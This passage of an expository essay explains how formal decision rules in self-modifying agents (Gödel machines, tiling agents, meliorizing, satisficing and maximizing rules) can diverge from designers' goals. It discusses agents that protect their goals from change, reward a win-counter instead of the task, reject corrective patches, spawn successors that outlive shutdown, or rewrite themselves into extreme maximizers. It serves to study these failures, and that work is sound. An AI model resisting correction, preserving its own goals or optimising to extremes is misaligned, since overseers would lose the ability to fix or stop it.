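# How formal decision rules in self-modifying agents can diverge from their designers' goals

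## What is a self-modifying agent, and where can it part from its designers?

A self-modifying agent is a computer program, or a machine that runs one, whose actions can change its own program, its goal or how it makes later choices. Its designers cannot check every future version, so they give it a decision rule, a formal test that a change must pass before the agent adopts it. The rule can work exactly as written and still let through a change that is disastrous for people. Computer scientists and mathematicians have studied this possibility since the early 2000s, first with thought experiments and theorems and more recently with working systems.

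*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes an early formal design for a program that rewrites any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost any advanced agent would try to protect its goal from change. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, announced in a 2013 post and supported by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, modelled agents that approve the construction of agents very like themselves. The subject gained practical cases in 2025 and 2026, when coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing and running software, began to edit parts of their own programs.

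### The basic terms

In this literature, an agent is anything that takes in information and chooses actions based on it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) uses a standard model in which the agent acts, the environment returns an observation, and the cycle repeats. The history is the list of all actions and observations so far. A policy assigns a next action to every possible history. The agent also has a belief, which gives the probability of each observation that might follow an action.

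Consider a heating controller in a house. Its history consists of past temperatures and boiler settings, and its policy determines what the boiler does next after any given history. Suppose the controller can also replace its own control program.

A utility function is a formula that gives each outcome or history a number, and the agent tries to make that number high. Everitt and colleagues score every step between 0 and 1 and add up the scores, giving later steps less weight. The total is u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ and so on, where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a step ten turns away counts about a third as much as the present one. Schmidhuber's typical formula adds up, without discounting, the rewards the machine can expect from now until the end of its lifetime.

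Agents seldom know which outcome an action will bring, so they use expected utility, the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Suppose the controller scores a year of heating on a scale where 100 is excellent, and it considers a rewrite that starts the boiler later each morning. In a mild winter, which has a probability of 0.9, the year would score 80. In a severe winter, which has a probability of 0.1, the pipes would burst and the year would score 0. The expected utility of the rewrite is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 0 = 72. Keeping the present program would score 70 in either kind of winter, so the value of keeping is 70.

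The criterion of action is the rule that says when the agent may take an action, including a change to itself. If the controller's criterion allows any rewrite with an expected utility above the value of keeping, the later start passes by two points. It would fail if the probability of a severe winter were 0.2, which would lower its expected utility to 64, or if the designers had entered burst pipes at −100, which would lower it to 62. A reasonable gamble sometimes loses, so burst pipes alone don't show that the rule is faulty, but the designers have cause for complaint when the agent takes gambles they would have refused.

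In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, Omohundro (2009) gives the usual reason for describing an agent's aims by a single number. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and spend money without ever becoming better off by their own standards. He says the expected utility theorem of economics shows that an agent must act as if it maximized some utility function or else be open to losses of this kind. That is a strong reading of the theorem, which applies to agents whose preferences already meet certain consistency conditions, and a real program need not meet them. The utility function is best taken as a modelling assumption that makes the problem exact enough to reason about.

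Everitt and colleagues model self-modification by giving every action two parts: something the agent does in the world, and a choice of the policy it will follow at the next step. An agent that always chooses its current policy again does not modify itself. In a second version, the agent chooses its next utility function, and its policy changes as a result. The two versions are similar because, for any policy, one can write a utility function that gives maximum utility for following that policy and none for departing from it. An agent that can rewrite its utility function can therefore adopt any behaviour. The model is a deliberate exaggeration, since it lets the agent make any modification at any time.

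Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification on this definition. A controller that learns how slowly the house warms up will act differently in February than it did in November, but the same fixed program turns its records into settings throughout. A reader commenting on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* objects that nearly any form of learning is a type of self-modification, and that current algorithms do it all the time. The objection is partly right, because where the fixed program ends depends partly on how one describes the system. The narrower definition is still the useful one here because it picks out the cases in which an agent can replace the procedure that does the learning and choosing, and in which something has to decide whether to allow the replacement.

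### Rewriting oneself and building another

An agent can also build a second agent to carry on its work instead of changing its own code. The heating controller might load a new program onto a spare processor in the boiler and give it control of the valves. As with self-modification, the existing program selects a program that will act later. It has to do so without working through every choice the later program will make, since a successor whose every move it could already predict would add little. "Successor" therefore means either the agent that exists after a self-modification or a new agent built by the first.

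A rule that treats the two cases differently is easy to get round. Omohundro considers designers who give an agent a revulsion against changing its own source code. The agent might then build proxy agents to run the computations it cannot run itself, or add an interpreted layer on top of its basic program and change only that layer. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe the underlying difficulty in *Embedded Agency*. Traditional models of rational action treat the agent as cleanly separate from its environment, but a real agent is a physical part of it. Everitt and colleagues accordingly count it as self-modification when a humanoid robot plugs itself into a terminal to patch its code, and also when a Mars rover drives into a rock and damages its computer, because both events change what the machine will do afterwards.

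An agent's decision rule is applied to the same question whether the agent rewrites itself or builds a successor, but the difference matters in practice to the people in charge. Building a successor leaves two agents where there was one. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) notes that if someone shuts down the original agent, the agents it created may keep running, and these may have created others in turn. A bad successor can therefore be harder to recall than a bad rewrite.

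### Four places where the gap can open

An agent's utility function, its criterion for action and the source of its proposed rewrites are distinct from one another and from the designers' goal, though discussions of the problem often conflate them. Schmidhuber's machine clearly separates the first three. Its axioms include the utility function, a proof searcher produces candidate programs and proofs about them, and the machine switches to a candidate only when the proof ends in a theorem of the required form. The machine contains the designers' goal only to the extent that the axioms capture it.

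We first assume that every part of the heating controller works as intended. Its designers want warm residents, intact pipes and a modest bill. The utility function scores all of this over a full year, using readings from every room. The criterion compares the year's expected utility under a new program with the value of keeping the current one. A search program writes the candidate programs, tests them on a simulated house and reports every trial. We can then introduce a fault into one part at a time.

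**The designers' goal** can itself be mistaken. Suppose the designers want bedrooms at 14 degrees at night because they believe cool rooms suit everybody. The utility function represents this goal accurately, the search program finds the cheapest way to meet it, and the result correctly passes the criterion. A frail resident of eighty-six falls ill in the cold. An engineer who compared the controller with its specification would find nothing to correct. Strictly speaking, the agent has not parted from its designers, since both are wrong in the same way, and better formal rules would not help with that.

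**The utility function.** Now the designers want the right thing, but their formula uses only the thermometer in the hall. The search program proposes closing the bedroom radiators and holding the hall at 20 degrees. Its report is truthful and the comparison is correct, so the agent accepts the proposal and the bedrooms go cold. A sample axiom in Schmidhuber's paper is similarly narrow. It adds 3 to the total reward whenever two particular bits of storage, which only outside input can change, both equal 1. The designers presumably arranged for those bits to represent something, but the machine's proofs concern the bits themselves. Omohundro describes a similar case, in which a chess program has an internal register that counts its wins. If the formula rewards a high number in the register, a subprogram that increases the number scores better than one that plays chess.

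**The criterion of action.** Suppose every room has a thermometer again and the utility function covers the whole year, but the criterion compares programs only by what they will score over the next seven days. In April the search program offers a candidate that burns slightly less gas because it lacks the frost-protection routine, which fires the boiler briefly on freezing nights. According to the accompanying report, the pipes are likely to burst in January, and the utility function would give such a year a very low score. The candidate still passes because the criterion doesn't use the year's score.

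**The source of the rewrites.** Suppose the year-long comparison is also restored, but the search program passes on only the trials from mild winters, perhaps because its simulated house has no other kind. The candidate without frost protection then scores 80, against 70 for keeping the current program, so the criterion approves it. A full record, with one severe winter in five, would have lowered the candidate's score to 64, and the criterion would have rejected it. A source can also fail less noticeably by never proposing the one rewrite that would have helped, since a criterion can approve only the programs it receives.

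One could attribute this last failure to the criterion, because a stricter one would have required the missing trials. The designer does choose where the criterion ends and the search program begins. Separating them is useful because the designer can then fix either one without changing the other, by lengthening the comparison or replacing the search program. Neither change would have corrected the thermometer's placement in the hall.

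Everitt, Lea and Hutter divide the problems somewhat differently in their review of artificial general intelligence (AI that equals or exceeds people across a wide variety of tasks). They separate value specification, which is getting a system to work towards the right goals, from reliability, which is keeping it to the goals its designers gave it. The cold bedrooms are a problem of value specification, while self-modification comes under reliability, since a utility function that was right on the first day does not guarantee what a later version will do.

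### What self-modification adds to ordinary error

A conventional thermostat with a bad program makes the same mistake every winter until somebody replaces it, but even a serious mistake doesn't change how people find and fix such faults. A self-modifying agent can lose that protection, because a change it accepts may include a new criterion for accepting changes.

The model of Everitt and colleagues makes this precise. The agent's first policy selects only the first action. That action names the second policy, which selects the second action and names the third, and so on. Designers can examine the first policy thoroughly, but it affects later actions only through the successor it picked. Schmidhuber's machine has the same feature by design, since a rewrite can replace the whole program, including the part that searches for proofs.

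Suppose the candidate without frost protection in the April rewrite also contains a new criterion that compares outcomes over one day instead of seven. The shorter comparison saves a little computing time, and no frost is due that week, so the controller approves the whole package under the old criterion. On a mild day in December, an engineer submits a patch to restore the frost protection. Over the next twenty-four hours the patch would have a slight drawback and no benefit, so the controller rejects it. Under the seven-day criterion, it would have approved the same patch as soon as a hard frost was forecast within the week. Each comparison was correct under the criterion in force at the time, but accepting the flawed rewrite removed the check that might have caught the error.

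Omohundro describes the same permanence from the agent's side. A more efficient algorithm benefits the agent for the rest of its existence, while a rewrite that subtly alters its goals could ruin its whole future by the standard of its present goals, so he expects capable agents to deliberate carefully before they change their own code. Such care protects the goal the agent already has, which may be the hall thermometer. Thórisson, Nivel and colleagues (2012), in *Approaches and Assumptions of Self-Programming*, are less optimistic about the benefits. They grant that a system that can program itself should in theory be better equipped to improve, but another program has to guide the process, so the ability guarantees no advantage over a conventional design and may leave the system worse off. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) examines the conditions under which an agent's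 properties last through such changes. A property "tiles" when each version of the agent passes it on to the next, and a tiling agent is one whose rule approves successors that follow the same rule.

Good changes persist too. If an early rewrite had lengthened the comparison to a full year, every later proposal would have been judged by a better test. The December episode also assumes that the engineer needs the controller's approval to change it. If she can open the casing and swap the chip, the damage stops at one bad winter. Nobody doubts that she can do this with a heating controller. For more capable agents, researchers call the corresponding property corrigibility, the agent's readiness to let people correct it, change it or switch it off.

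## How can a rule that accepts only improvements endorse a disaster?

The heating controller compared every rewrite with the 70 points its present program would score if nothing changed all year. Researchers call this seemingly cautious rule meliorizing. The agent accepts a change whenever it expects the change to do better than keeping the present program. But a controller that keeps its program also keeps searching for a better one, and the 70 points left out any improvement it might find by February. The omission wastes only a little gas here, but Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe a case in their 2013 paper in which it leads to almost seven billion deaths.

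The case may also count against the Gödel machine, the self-rewriting program that Schmidhuber designed. Whether it does depends on how the machine works, because its comparison is much more careful than the controller's.

### How a Gödel machine works

The name refers to the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed formulas about their own unprovability. Schmidhuber used similar self-reference to design a program that can prove theorems about its own future behaviour.

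The hardware runs once, from time step 1 to T. Its state s at any step is a string of bits that holds the software p, the latest input and whatever the software has stored. The software begins with two parts. A problem solver acts on the world, for example by steering a robot, and may do this quite badly. A proof searcher runs alongside it and looks for a better p.

What counts as better depends on the utility function. Schmidhuber's typical one is

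u(s, Env) = E_μ[ r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here Env is the state of the environment, r is the reward at each step, and E_μ is the expected value when the environment responds according to the probabilities μ. If the designers don't know μ, they supply a set M of possibilities. An action that lengthens the machine's life can raise the total reward by adding steps. Designers can use a different formula, such as one for the worst case or for reward per unit of time, as long as they can write it in the machine's formal language.

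The machine reasons from axioms, statements it takes as given. They describe how the hardware moves from one step to the next, what resources each operation uses and which inputs count as reward, how the environment may behave, the ordinary rules of arithmetic and probability, the initial contents of the memory, and the utility function. The initial contents include p itself. Schmidhuber relies on the fact that a program can contain a full description of itself, as programmers have long shown by writing software that prints its own code.

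The proof searcher tests small programs called proof techniques, each of which writes a proof line by line. A technique has instructions for adding only axioms, valid inferences from earlier lines, and time-stamped readings of the machine's own memory, so it cannot add an invalid step. The technique also writes a candidate rewrite into a part of the memory named switchprog.

The searcher gives each technique a share of the running time in proportion to a probability set in advance, which is higher for shorter techniques. Schmidhuber shows that this takes at most a constant factor longer than running the right technique alone. The factor depends on that technique's probability, not on the difficulty of the task, and it can be huge. If there are only two instructions to choose from, a technique 40 instructions long has a probability of 1 in 2⁴⁰, which makes the factor about a trillion. Schmidhuber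 responds that the searcher's own code is part of p, so the machine can find and install a faster searcher.

### The target theorem

The searcher is looking for a proof of one particular kind of statement, which Schmidhuber calls a target theorem. The memory contains a single bit named switchbit, normally 0. Setting it to 1 leads the machine to run switchprog. The target theorem compares two futures that differ only in the value of this bit at a time t₁ in the near future:

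u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁)]

The left side is the expected reward if the machine runs the candidate rewrite at t₁. The right side is the expected reward if it keeps p. Once the machine has a proof, a routine named check() confirms that there is still time before t₁, sets the bit, waits until t₁ has passed and hands control to the candidate. The candidate may then rewrite everything, including the axioms, except the memory that the hardware reserves, such as the clock and the input.

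The proof does not need a numerical value for either side of the comparison. If a rewrite would double the speed of a subroutine that the searcher uses constantly, and installing it takes a moment, the machine may be able to prove that making the change is better than not making it without calculating its total lifetime reward.

From this set-up, Schmidhuber derives his Global Optimality Theorem. It assumes that the designers can express the utility function formally and that the axioms are consistent, meaning that no contradiction follows from them. Under those assumptions, whenever the machine rewrites itself after proving a target theorem, starting the rewrite has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. This follows because at t₁ the machine either runs the candidate or goes on searching, and the value of keeping includes the benefits of every candidate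 the searcher would find later, possibly infinitely many. If one of them made waiting the better choice, the value of keeping would be larger than the value of running the candidate, and the searcher could not have proved that it was smaller. In *The New AI*, Schmidhuber says that none of the alternatives is "worth waiting for". *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) restates the theorem with the same two assumptions and claims its guarantee for a self-improvement scheme of its own.

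This is why Schmidhuber says the rule is not greedy. A greedy rule picks whatever looks best at the next step, so it can get stuck where every small change makes things worse although a large one would help. One of his examples is a machine expected to run for 100 years that spends the first ten building faster hardware. Suppose it earns 1 point a year with its present program and nothing while it builds. Keeping the present program would earn 100 points, while the project leaves only 90 years of earning, so the project passes if the new hardware raises the yearly reward by more than about 11 per cent. A greedy rule that counted only the first year's reward would reject it.

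The comparison also covers what the new program will go on to do. Schmidhuber (2009) argues in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* that this prevents destructive later self-changes, because the machine makes the first change only if it is provably useful when all the later changes it leads to are taken into account. Designers of learning systems sometimes add a second program to improve the first, which raises the question of what should improve the second. In the Gödel machine, a single proof covers all these levels. A rewrite of the utility function must also be provably useful as judged by the current utility function, though agents that can change their own goals raise further problems.

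Schmidhuber also offers a relaxed target theorem, in which "at least as high as" replaces "higher than". The machine then changes itself as soon as it can prove that the change will do no harm, and the optimality result is correspondingly weaker. He illustrates it with an agent that has an empty fridge at eight in the evening, half an hour before the shops close, and no time to work out the best route. A limited rewrite that sends the agent out immediately, and leaves the route and the next day's plans for later, is much easier to justify than a complete new program.

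Whether the machine can prove a target theorem depends on the task and the axioms. In Schmidhuber's easy example, every press of a lever yields a reward. A machine that starts with a slow general method, which has a long set-up phase without reward, needs only a short proof that it should stop and press the lever instead. But mathematicians can construct tasks for which no target theorem has a proof, and a machine with limited time cannot use an improvement unless it finds the proof in time. People adopt changes every day based on a trial, so Schmidhuber is too quick to dismiss these limits by arguing that humans could not do much without a proof either.

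Schmidhuber accepts that a Gödel machine may delete most of its software, including its proof searcher, if repeating one action forever earns the highest reward. Under his theorem, a rewrite that ends all further improvement is acceptable whenever it has higher utility than continuing the search.

### The asteroid case

In section 8 of their paper, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff imagine an agent whose present plan will leave 7 billion people to die when an asteroid strikes. The agent finds a rewrite that would save 1,000 of them and make no further improvements. The agent's utility function counts lives, as its designers want, and the forecast for the rewrite is accurate. If the agent accepts, the fault lies in how it compares its options. The post that announced the paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, calls Schmidhuber's criterion for swapping programs "underspecified". A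 calculation that uses the paper's two figures, but does not come from the paper, illustrates how much can depend on the missing specification.

Suppose utility is the number of people saved, so the rewrite is worth 1,000. If the value of not rewriting counts only the present plan, which saves nobody, that value is 0 and the agent accepts the rewrite. The rewrite also ends the search, so the other 6,999,999,000 people die even though the agent accepted only an improvement. The agent would also have accepted a rewrite that saved one person, and if it had found that one first, it would never have considered the one that saved 1,000.

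*Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) gives a formal model of a meliorizing agent in which this choice must be explicit. One component suggests an action with a proof, and another checks the proof. The agent takes the action only if a valid proof shows that the action's expected utility is at least that of a fallback policy. Otherwise, it follows the fallback. The value of keeping is therefore the value of the fallback. If the fallback is to leave the asteroid alone, the rule guarantees only an outcome no worse than everyone's death. The same rule would set a much higher standard if the fallback were to keep looking for a rescue until the last possible day.

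Now suppose the value of keeping includes proposals the agent might find later. Let q be the chance that further searching finds a plan in time to save everyone, and assume for simplicity that it otherwise finds nothing. The value of keeping is then 7 billion × q, which reaches 1,000 when q is 1 in 7 million.

| Chance that further search saves everyone | Value of keeping, in expected lives | Does the rewrite that saves 1,000 pass? |
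|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 70 | Yes |
| 1 in 7 million | 1,000 | Only under the relaxed test |
| 1 in 1 million | 7,000 | No |
| 1 in 100 | 70 million | No |

A less ambitious plan that saves a million people would need better odds, more than 1 in 1,000, to outweigh the rewrite.

These thresholds assume that the offer lapses if the agent does not take it at once. If the agent could save the rewrite and run it on the last day with the same effect, it would lose nothing by waiting. The value of keeping would be 7 billion × q + 1,000 × (1 − q), which is more than 1,000 for any q above zero, so the agent would reject the swap even if q were one in a trillion. But an evacuation takes time, and most rescue offers get worse with delay, so the right threshold would lie somewhere between zero and 1 in 7 million.

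Accepting the rewrite is sometimes right. If the search has a 1 in 100 million chance of succeeding, continuing it saves 70 people in expectation, while accepting the rewrite saves 1,000 for certain. Designers who count every life equally should then want the agent to accept, even though the asteroid will still kill almost everyone. The agent's rule contributes to the disaster when it assigns no value to a search that had a real chance of succeeding.

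The result changes again if the agent must have a proof. Suppose the axioms describe the asteroid and the computer but put no useful limit on q. The agent can prove only that q lies between 0 and 1, so keeping the present program is worth between 0 and 7 billion lives. It cannot prove that the rewrite is better or worse. A Gödel machine would therefore keep running its present program, and if the search finds nothing, the thousand die with everybody else. A proof that q is at most 1 in 10 million would justify the rewrite, since keeping the present program would then be worth at most 700 lives. The relaxed target theorem doesn't help, because "at least as high as" also needs a proof.

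The designers can make this deadlock more or less likely. If they give the machine a single set of probabilities over all the environments it might face, q has a definite value, though the machine may be unable to calculate it. If they give it only the set M and ask for a proof that holds for every member, the swap fails as soon as M contains one environment in which the search is likely to succeed, even if the search would fail in all the others.

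### Does Schmidhuber's reply succeed?

Schmidhuber never discusses the asteroid, but his papers contain a reply to the version in which only the present plan counts. He writes that leaving p as it is already includes the alternatives that an unmodified p might find later. His formula supports this, because on the right side of the target theorem p, which includes the proof searcher, keeps running. A machine with a true description of itself could not treat the search as worthless, so if q were 1 in 100 it could not prove that saving 1,000 people was the better choice. The asteroid case is a good objection to the bare rule "accept whatever beats the present plan", but it does not show that a full Gödel machine would accept the swap.

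The reply requires the axioms to be true, while the theorem assumes only that they are consistent. Designers might include an axiom that nothing can deflect an asteroid of this size, which could be false without contradicting the others. The machine would then prove that further searching for a deflection plan is pointless and accept the rewrite that saves 1,000, while still satisfying the theorem's assumptions. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* notes in its defence of proof-based methods that a proof is only as strong as its axioms.

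One objection to the reply is that the result still depends on which rewrites the searcher proposes. Suppose a short program would save everyone, but the searcher would not reach the proof for it until a year after the impact. For this machine the value of keeping is 0, so it is right to take the thousand. A searcher that tried its techniques in another order might have found the proof in a week. Schmidhuber acknowledges this dependence, describing the chosen rewrite as the best "relative to the given resource limitations and initial proof search strategy". "Globally optimal" therefore means better than waiting for what this searcher would find, and a rewrite that meets this standard may still be far worse than the best program that exists. The designers would have to look for the fault in the source of the rewrites, because the comparison was correct.

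A more serious difficulty is that the machine has to predict the results of its own search. To accept the swap, it must prove an upper limit on what the search would be worth. It cannot do this by listing what the search would discover, because it would already have made those discoveries. Sometimes a general argument is enough. For example, no policy can earn more from the lever than one reward per press, and the laws of motion might show that nobody can still save more than 1,000 people. Without such an argument, running the search may be the quickest way to learn what it will find. Schmidhuber makes the same point about programs in general when he explains why his machine may read its own memory instead of deducing every result. But running the search uses up the days left before the impact.

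Schmidhuber's reply answers the charge that the machine would swap too early, but it makes the machine more likely to wait too long. If q is 1 in 100 million and the machine cannot prove it, the machine forgoes saving 1,000 people for certain to avoid an expected 70 deaths. He concedes that, in general, a Gödel machine must ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove, and the theorem's guarantee covers only the changes the machine makes.

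A better proof searcher would not remove this trade-off entirely. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) treats the Gödel machine as one example of a gate, an automatic check that accepts or rejects a proposed update. A gate is sound if it accepts only real improvements and complete if it accepts all of them. The paper proves that no computable gate that always returns a verdict can be both when the proposed programs can refer to the gate. For example, a candidate could look up the gate's verdict on itself, then work badly if the verdict is "accept" and well if it is "reject", so either verdict would be wrong. This holds even when the gate is designed to track exactly the score its designers care about.

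There is no need to expect such a perverse candidate in practice, and *The Self-Improvement Problem* also identifies a way to avoid the problem by limiting the evaluation and allowing only a finite set of proposals. The asteroid agent has a more ordinary problem, since its candidate is straightforward but the agent lacks a fact about its own prospects.

### Estimates instead of proofs

An engineer could let the agent estimate q from experience. If similar searches have found a full rescue in 3 of the last 200 emergencies, the agent would estimate q at 1 or 2 per cent, which is far above the threshold. That estimate would have to be about 100,000 times too high to change the decision. Rough figures are often good enough when the stakes are so unequal. They help less with a danger that has never occurred, because the agent can only guess whether its probability is 1 in a million or 1 in 100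 million.

Recent work has moved from proof to measurement because learning systems get their results from noisy tests. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical certificate that a change improves performance on a specified objective. One process proposes changes and a separate one confirms them. The designers also set a limit on the probability that the system will ever accept a change that is not an improvement. With a limit of 5 per cent, for instance, they might allow an error probability of 2.5 per cent at the first decision, 1.25 per cent at the second and half as much each time after that, so that the total never exceeds 5 per cent. If they instead allowed a fixed 1 per cent risk per change, the probability of at least one error over 100 independent changes would be about 63 per cent.

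This works well against changes that only look like improvements because of luck. But the rewrite that saves 1,000 people is a real improvement on the present plan, and more testing would only confirm it. It would therefore pass a certificate based on that comparison, unless the objective also counted the value of the search that the rewrite ends. Wu and colleagues find a trade-off like the one in the proof-based machine, in which a system that makes fewer wrong changes either misses more good ones or uses more resources for checking.

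*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) describes two systems that use other measures. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests its rewrites on a benchmark and keeps an archive of agents. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses which agents to build on by how well their descendants do, a rough way of giving credit for later improvements.

Schmidhuber's earlier method, the success-story algorithm, judged self-modifications after the fact. From time to time it undid any that had not been followed by a lasting rise in the rate of reward. The method can correct a mistake as long as the system keeps both the old version and the procedure for restoring it. It would not save the asteroid agent, which would have no chance to correct its mistake after the impact.

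The agent might do better to look for a smaller change. Schmidhuber's hungry agent went to the shop without settling everything else it would ever do, and the asteroid agent could likewise look for a rewrite that starts evacuating 1,000 people and leaves the search running. This is safer than the original offer, but it could still lower the chance of full rescue if the evacuation takes computing time from the search. On the same assumptions as before, with a chance of full rescue of a few per cent or less, saving the 1,000 people is worth lowering that chance by up to about 1 in 7 million. An agent that compared only the immediate results would not take this reduction into account.

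Designers can also drop the comparison with the present program. A satisficing agent accepts any action whose expected utility passes a fixed threshold, and a maximizing agent takes the available action with the highest expected utility. For an agent with limited computing power, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* considers satisficing too weak and maximizing impossible.

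## Is it safer to aim for good enough, or for the best?

A meliorizing agent has to work out the value of keeping its present program, which can be as hard as predicting its own discoveries. A satisficing agent doesn't need that value, because it compares each action only with a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 75, the heating controller could install the first rewrite it found with an expected score of 75 and stop looking.

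Aiming for good enough suits an agent with limited computing power. If one candidate in fifty passes and each takes a minute to assess, the search takes fifty minutes on average, however many other candidates exist. A threshold also seems to make successors easier to approve. Without predicting what its successor will do, the agent can check that the successor applies the same threshold and infer that whatever it does will be good enough.

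### What a threshold lets through

In section 8 of their 2013 paper, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff show how little a threshold rules out. Their agent has a threshold of 2 × 10¹⁵. It considers a lottery with a 30 per cent chance of 10¹⁶, a 60 per cent chance of 0 and a 10 per cent chance of −10¹⁶. The expected utility is

0.3 × 10¹⁶ + 0.6 × 0 + 0.1 × (−10¹⁶) = 2 × 10¹⁵

The lottery meets the threshold exactly, so the rule permits it. Designers who chose that threshold probably pictured an outcome near 2 × 10¹⁵, but none of the lottery's outcomes is close to that, and the agent has a 70% chance of ending up with nothing or worse.

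If the utility function correctly reflects how much the designers mind each outcome, they should regard the lottery as exactly as good as a certain 2 × 10¹⁵, despite the chance of a loss. The problem is that the rule doesn't compare the lottery with the agent's other options. The same lottery with the loss replaced by 0 would be worth 3 × 10¹⁵, but a satisficer has no reason to prefer it. A satisficer may even give up a program worth 5 × 10¹⁵ for the lottery, which a meliorizer would refuse to do. If a satisficer takes ten independent gambles of this kind, the chance of at least one loss of 10¹⁶ is about 65 per cent.

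A reader commenting on *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) describes an even worse gamble. An agent that needs an expected 9 paperclips could accept a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ of them, because the expected number is 10, even though it will almost certainly make none. The reader suggests capping the value of each outcome at 9 before taking the average, which makes the gamble practically worthless. A cap works on the first lottery too. If no outcome can count for more than 2 × 10¹⁵, the lottery's expected utility falls to −4 × 10¹⁴ and the agent rejects it. This simple change removes the cases in which an enormous prize makes up for a likely failure, but it doesn't protect the agent from proposals by a source that knows more than the agent does.

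### A source that chooses its moment

In section 7 of the same paper, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe an action that pays $50 if a coin has landed heads and $10 if tails. The agent cannot see the coin. With a fair coin, the action pays $30 on average, which passes a threshold of $20. But the agent considers the action only when another program proposes it, and that program can see the coin and proposes the action only on tails. The agent checks the $30 average, finds it correct, and accepts, so it receives $10 every time.

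The other program has told no lies about the payoffs and has hidden no trials. The agent goes wrong by averaging over every toss when it acts on only some of them. It should use the average given that the proposal has arrived. If the source makes the proposal with probability h after heads and t after tails, that average is

(50h + 10t) / (h + t)

This reaches $20 if t is at most three times h. The agent can therefore tolerate a fairly biased source if it knows roughly how biased the source is.

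In this case, an agent would also be wrong to reason, "My successor only does things worth $20, so building it is worth $20." The successor calculates an expected payoff above $20 for every action it approves, yet it never earns more than $10.

Proofs in logic do not fail in this way. The agent cannot prove that the action pays at least $20, because tails pays only $10. It can prove that the action pays at least $10, and this remains true no matter who proposes the action or when. Logic is monotonic, which means that adding a premise never cancels a theorem. Adding a premise can, however, change a probability. The chance of heads is one half given that somebody tossed a fair coin, but zero given also that this source has made its proposal. A hostile source can still waste the time of an agent that demands proofs, or keep better options from it, but it cannot make a valid conclusion from true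 axioms false.

A proof about an average gives much less protection. The agent could prove from the axioms that the action averages $30 over all tosses, and the theorem would be true but useless to it. Schmidhuber's target theorem also compares expected rewards. His formula helps by basing them on the machine's whole state, but the axioms would still have to describe correctly what the machine can infer from the arrival of a proposal.

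Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offer a repair that they call a hack. That description seems right, because a general solution would have to specify how the agent should weigh a proposal from a program with more knowledge than the agent has, and such a program would be the most useful source of proposals an agent could have.

### What it takes to find the best

A maximizing agent would turn down the lottery whenever it had a better option, and it would not settle for saving 1,000 people from an asteroid if it could save everyone. If the utility function fully captured the designers' goal, it would be hard to find a better rule than maximizing.

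An agent can show that a program scores above 75 by examining only that program, but to show that it has the highest expected utility, the agent must also assess every other program or find a general argument that covers them. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible programs that are 100 bits long, which is about as much storage as a dozen letters of text. A computer that assessed a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years. Short general arguments exist for simple tasks, such as Schmidhuber's lever, but few real tasks are like that.

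Designing an agent to make the best use of its computing time is a sensible way to build a working system. But this changes the agent's rule from taking the best action to taking the best action it happened to examine. An agent that wants to approve a successor on this basis doesn't know which actions the successor will examine.

Maximizing has a second problem, which more computing power makes worse. *Mild optimization*, a reference page on agents that do not push their goals to extremes, considers an agent whose utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. The agent has reason to keep working after it paints one car, because it can never be completely certain that the car is pink, and a 0.9999 probability of success scores higher than 0.999. Painting a second car, guarding the first, or inspecting the paint with a better camera would each raise the probability a little. If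 turning all the matter within reach into pink cars raised it by one more decimal place, a maximizer would do that.

The agent chooses the extreme outcome because its formula counts only the paint. It will sacrifice any amount of energy or space, and disrupt anyone's plans, for the smallest gain in what the formula counts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) gives a more familiar example, in which an agent tasked with making money on the stock market is indifferent to whether it causes a crash.

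A better formula can help. If the formula subtracted 0.001 for each hour of further work, the agent would not spend an hour raising the probability from 0.999 to 0.9999, because the gain is only 0.0009. But the designers then have to include everything that matters in the formula. *Mild optimization* adds that an agent told to keep its side effects small will try to get them as close to zero as it can, which may have strange results of its own, and that optimizing this hard tends to expose any flaw in how side effects are measured. How much damage an incomplete formula does depends on the goal and on what the agent can reach, and several theorems about imperfect scores are attempts to identify when the damage becomes catastrophic.

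### Why a satisficer may build a maximizer

A satisficer with a threshold of 0.95 could paint one car and stop. In an agent that cannot change itself, this is a real advantage over a maximizer, though the threshold does not rule out the extreme plan either. Armstrong's post argues that the advantage may not last once the agent can rewrite its own program. He starts from an inequality, in which U is the utility:

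E[U, if there is an agent maximizing U] ≥ E[U, if there is an agent satisficing U]

A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes chooses one with lower expected utility. Armstrong sets aside cases in which other agents punish maximizers for being maximizers. Suppose a satisficer has found a long, complicated plan that would reach its threshold. It could instead turn itself into a maximizer and leave the planning to the maximizer. This may be simpler if the agent can easily edit its own code.

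One reader of the post supplied a case in which rewriting is the only course that works. Sally is a satisficer with a threshold of 9 paperclips, and she appears on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses them she gets 10. As a satisficer she cannot refuse 9, because 9 meets her threshold. Before the toss, she compares her two prospects:

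- as a satisficer: ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5
- as a maximizer: ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9

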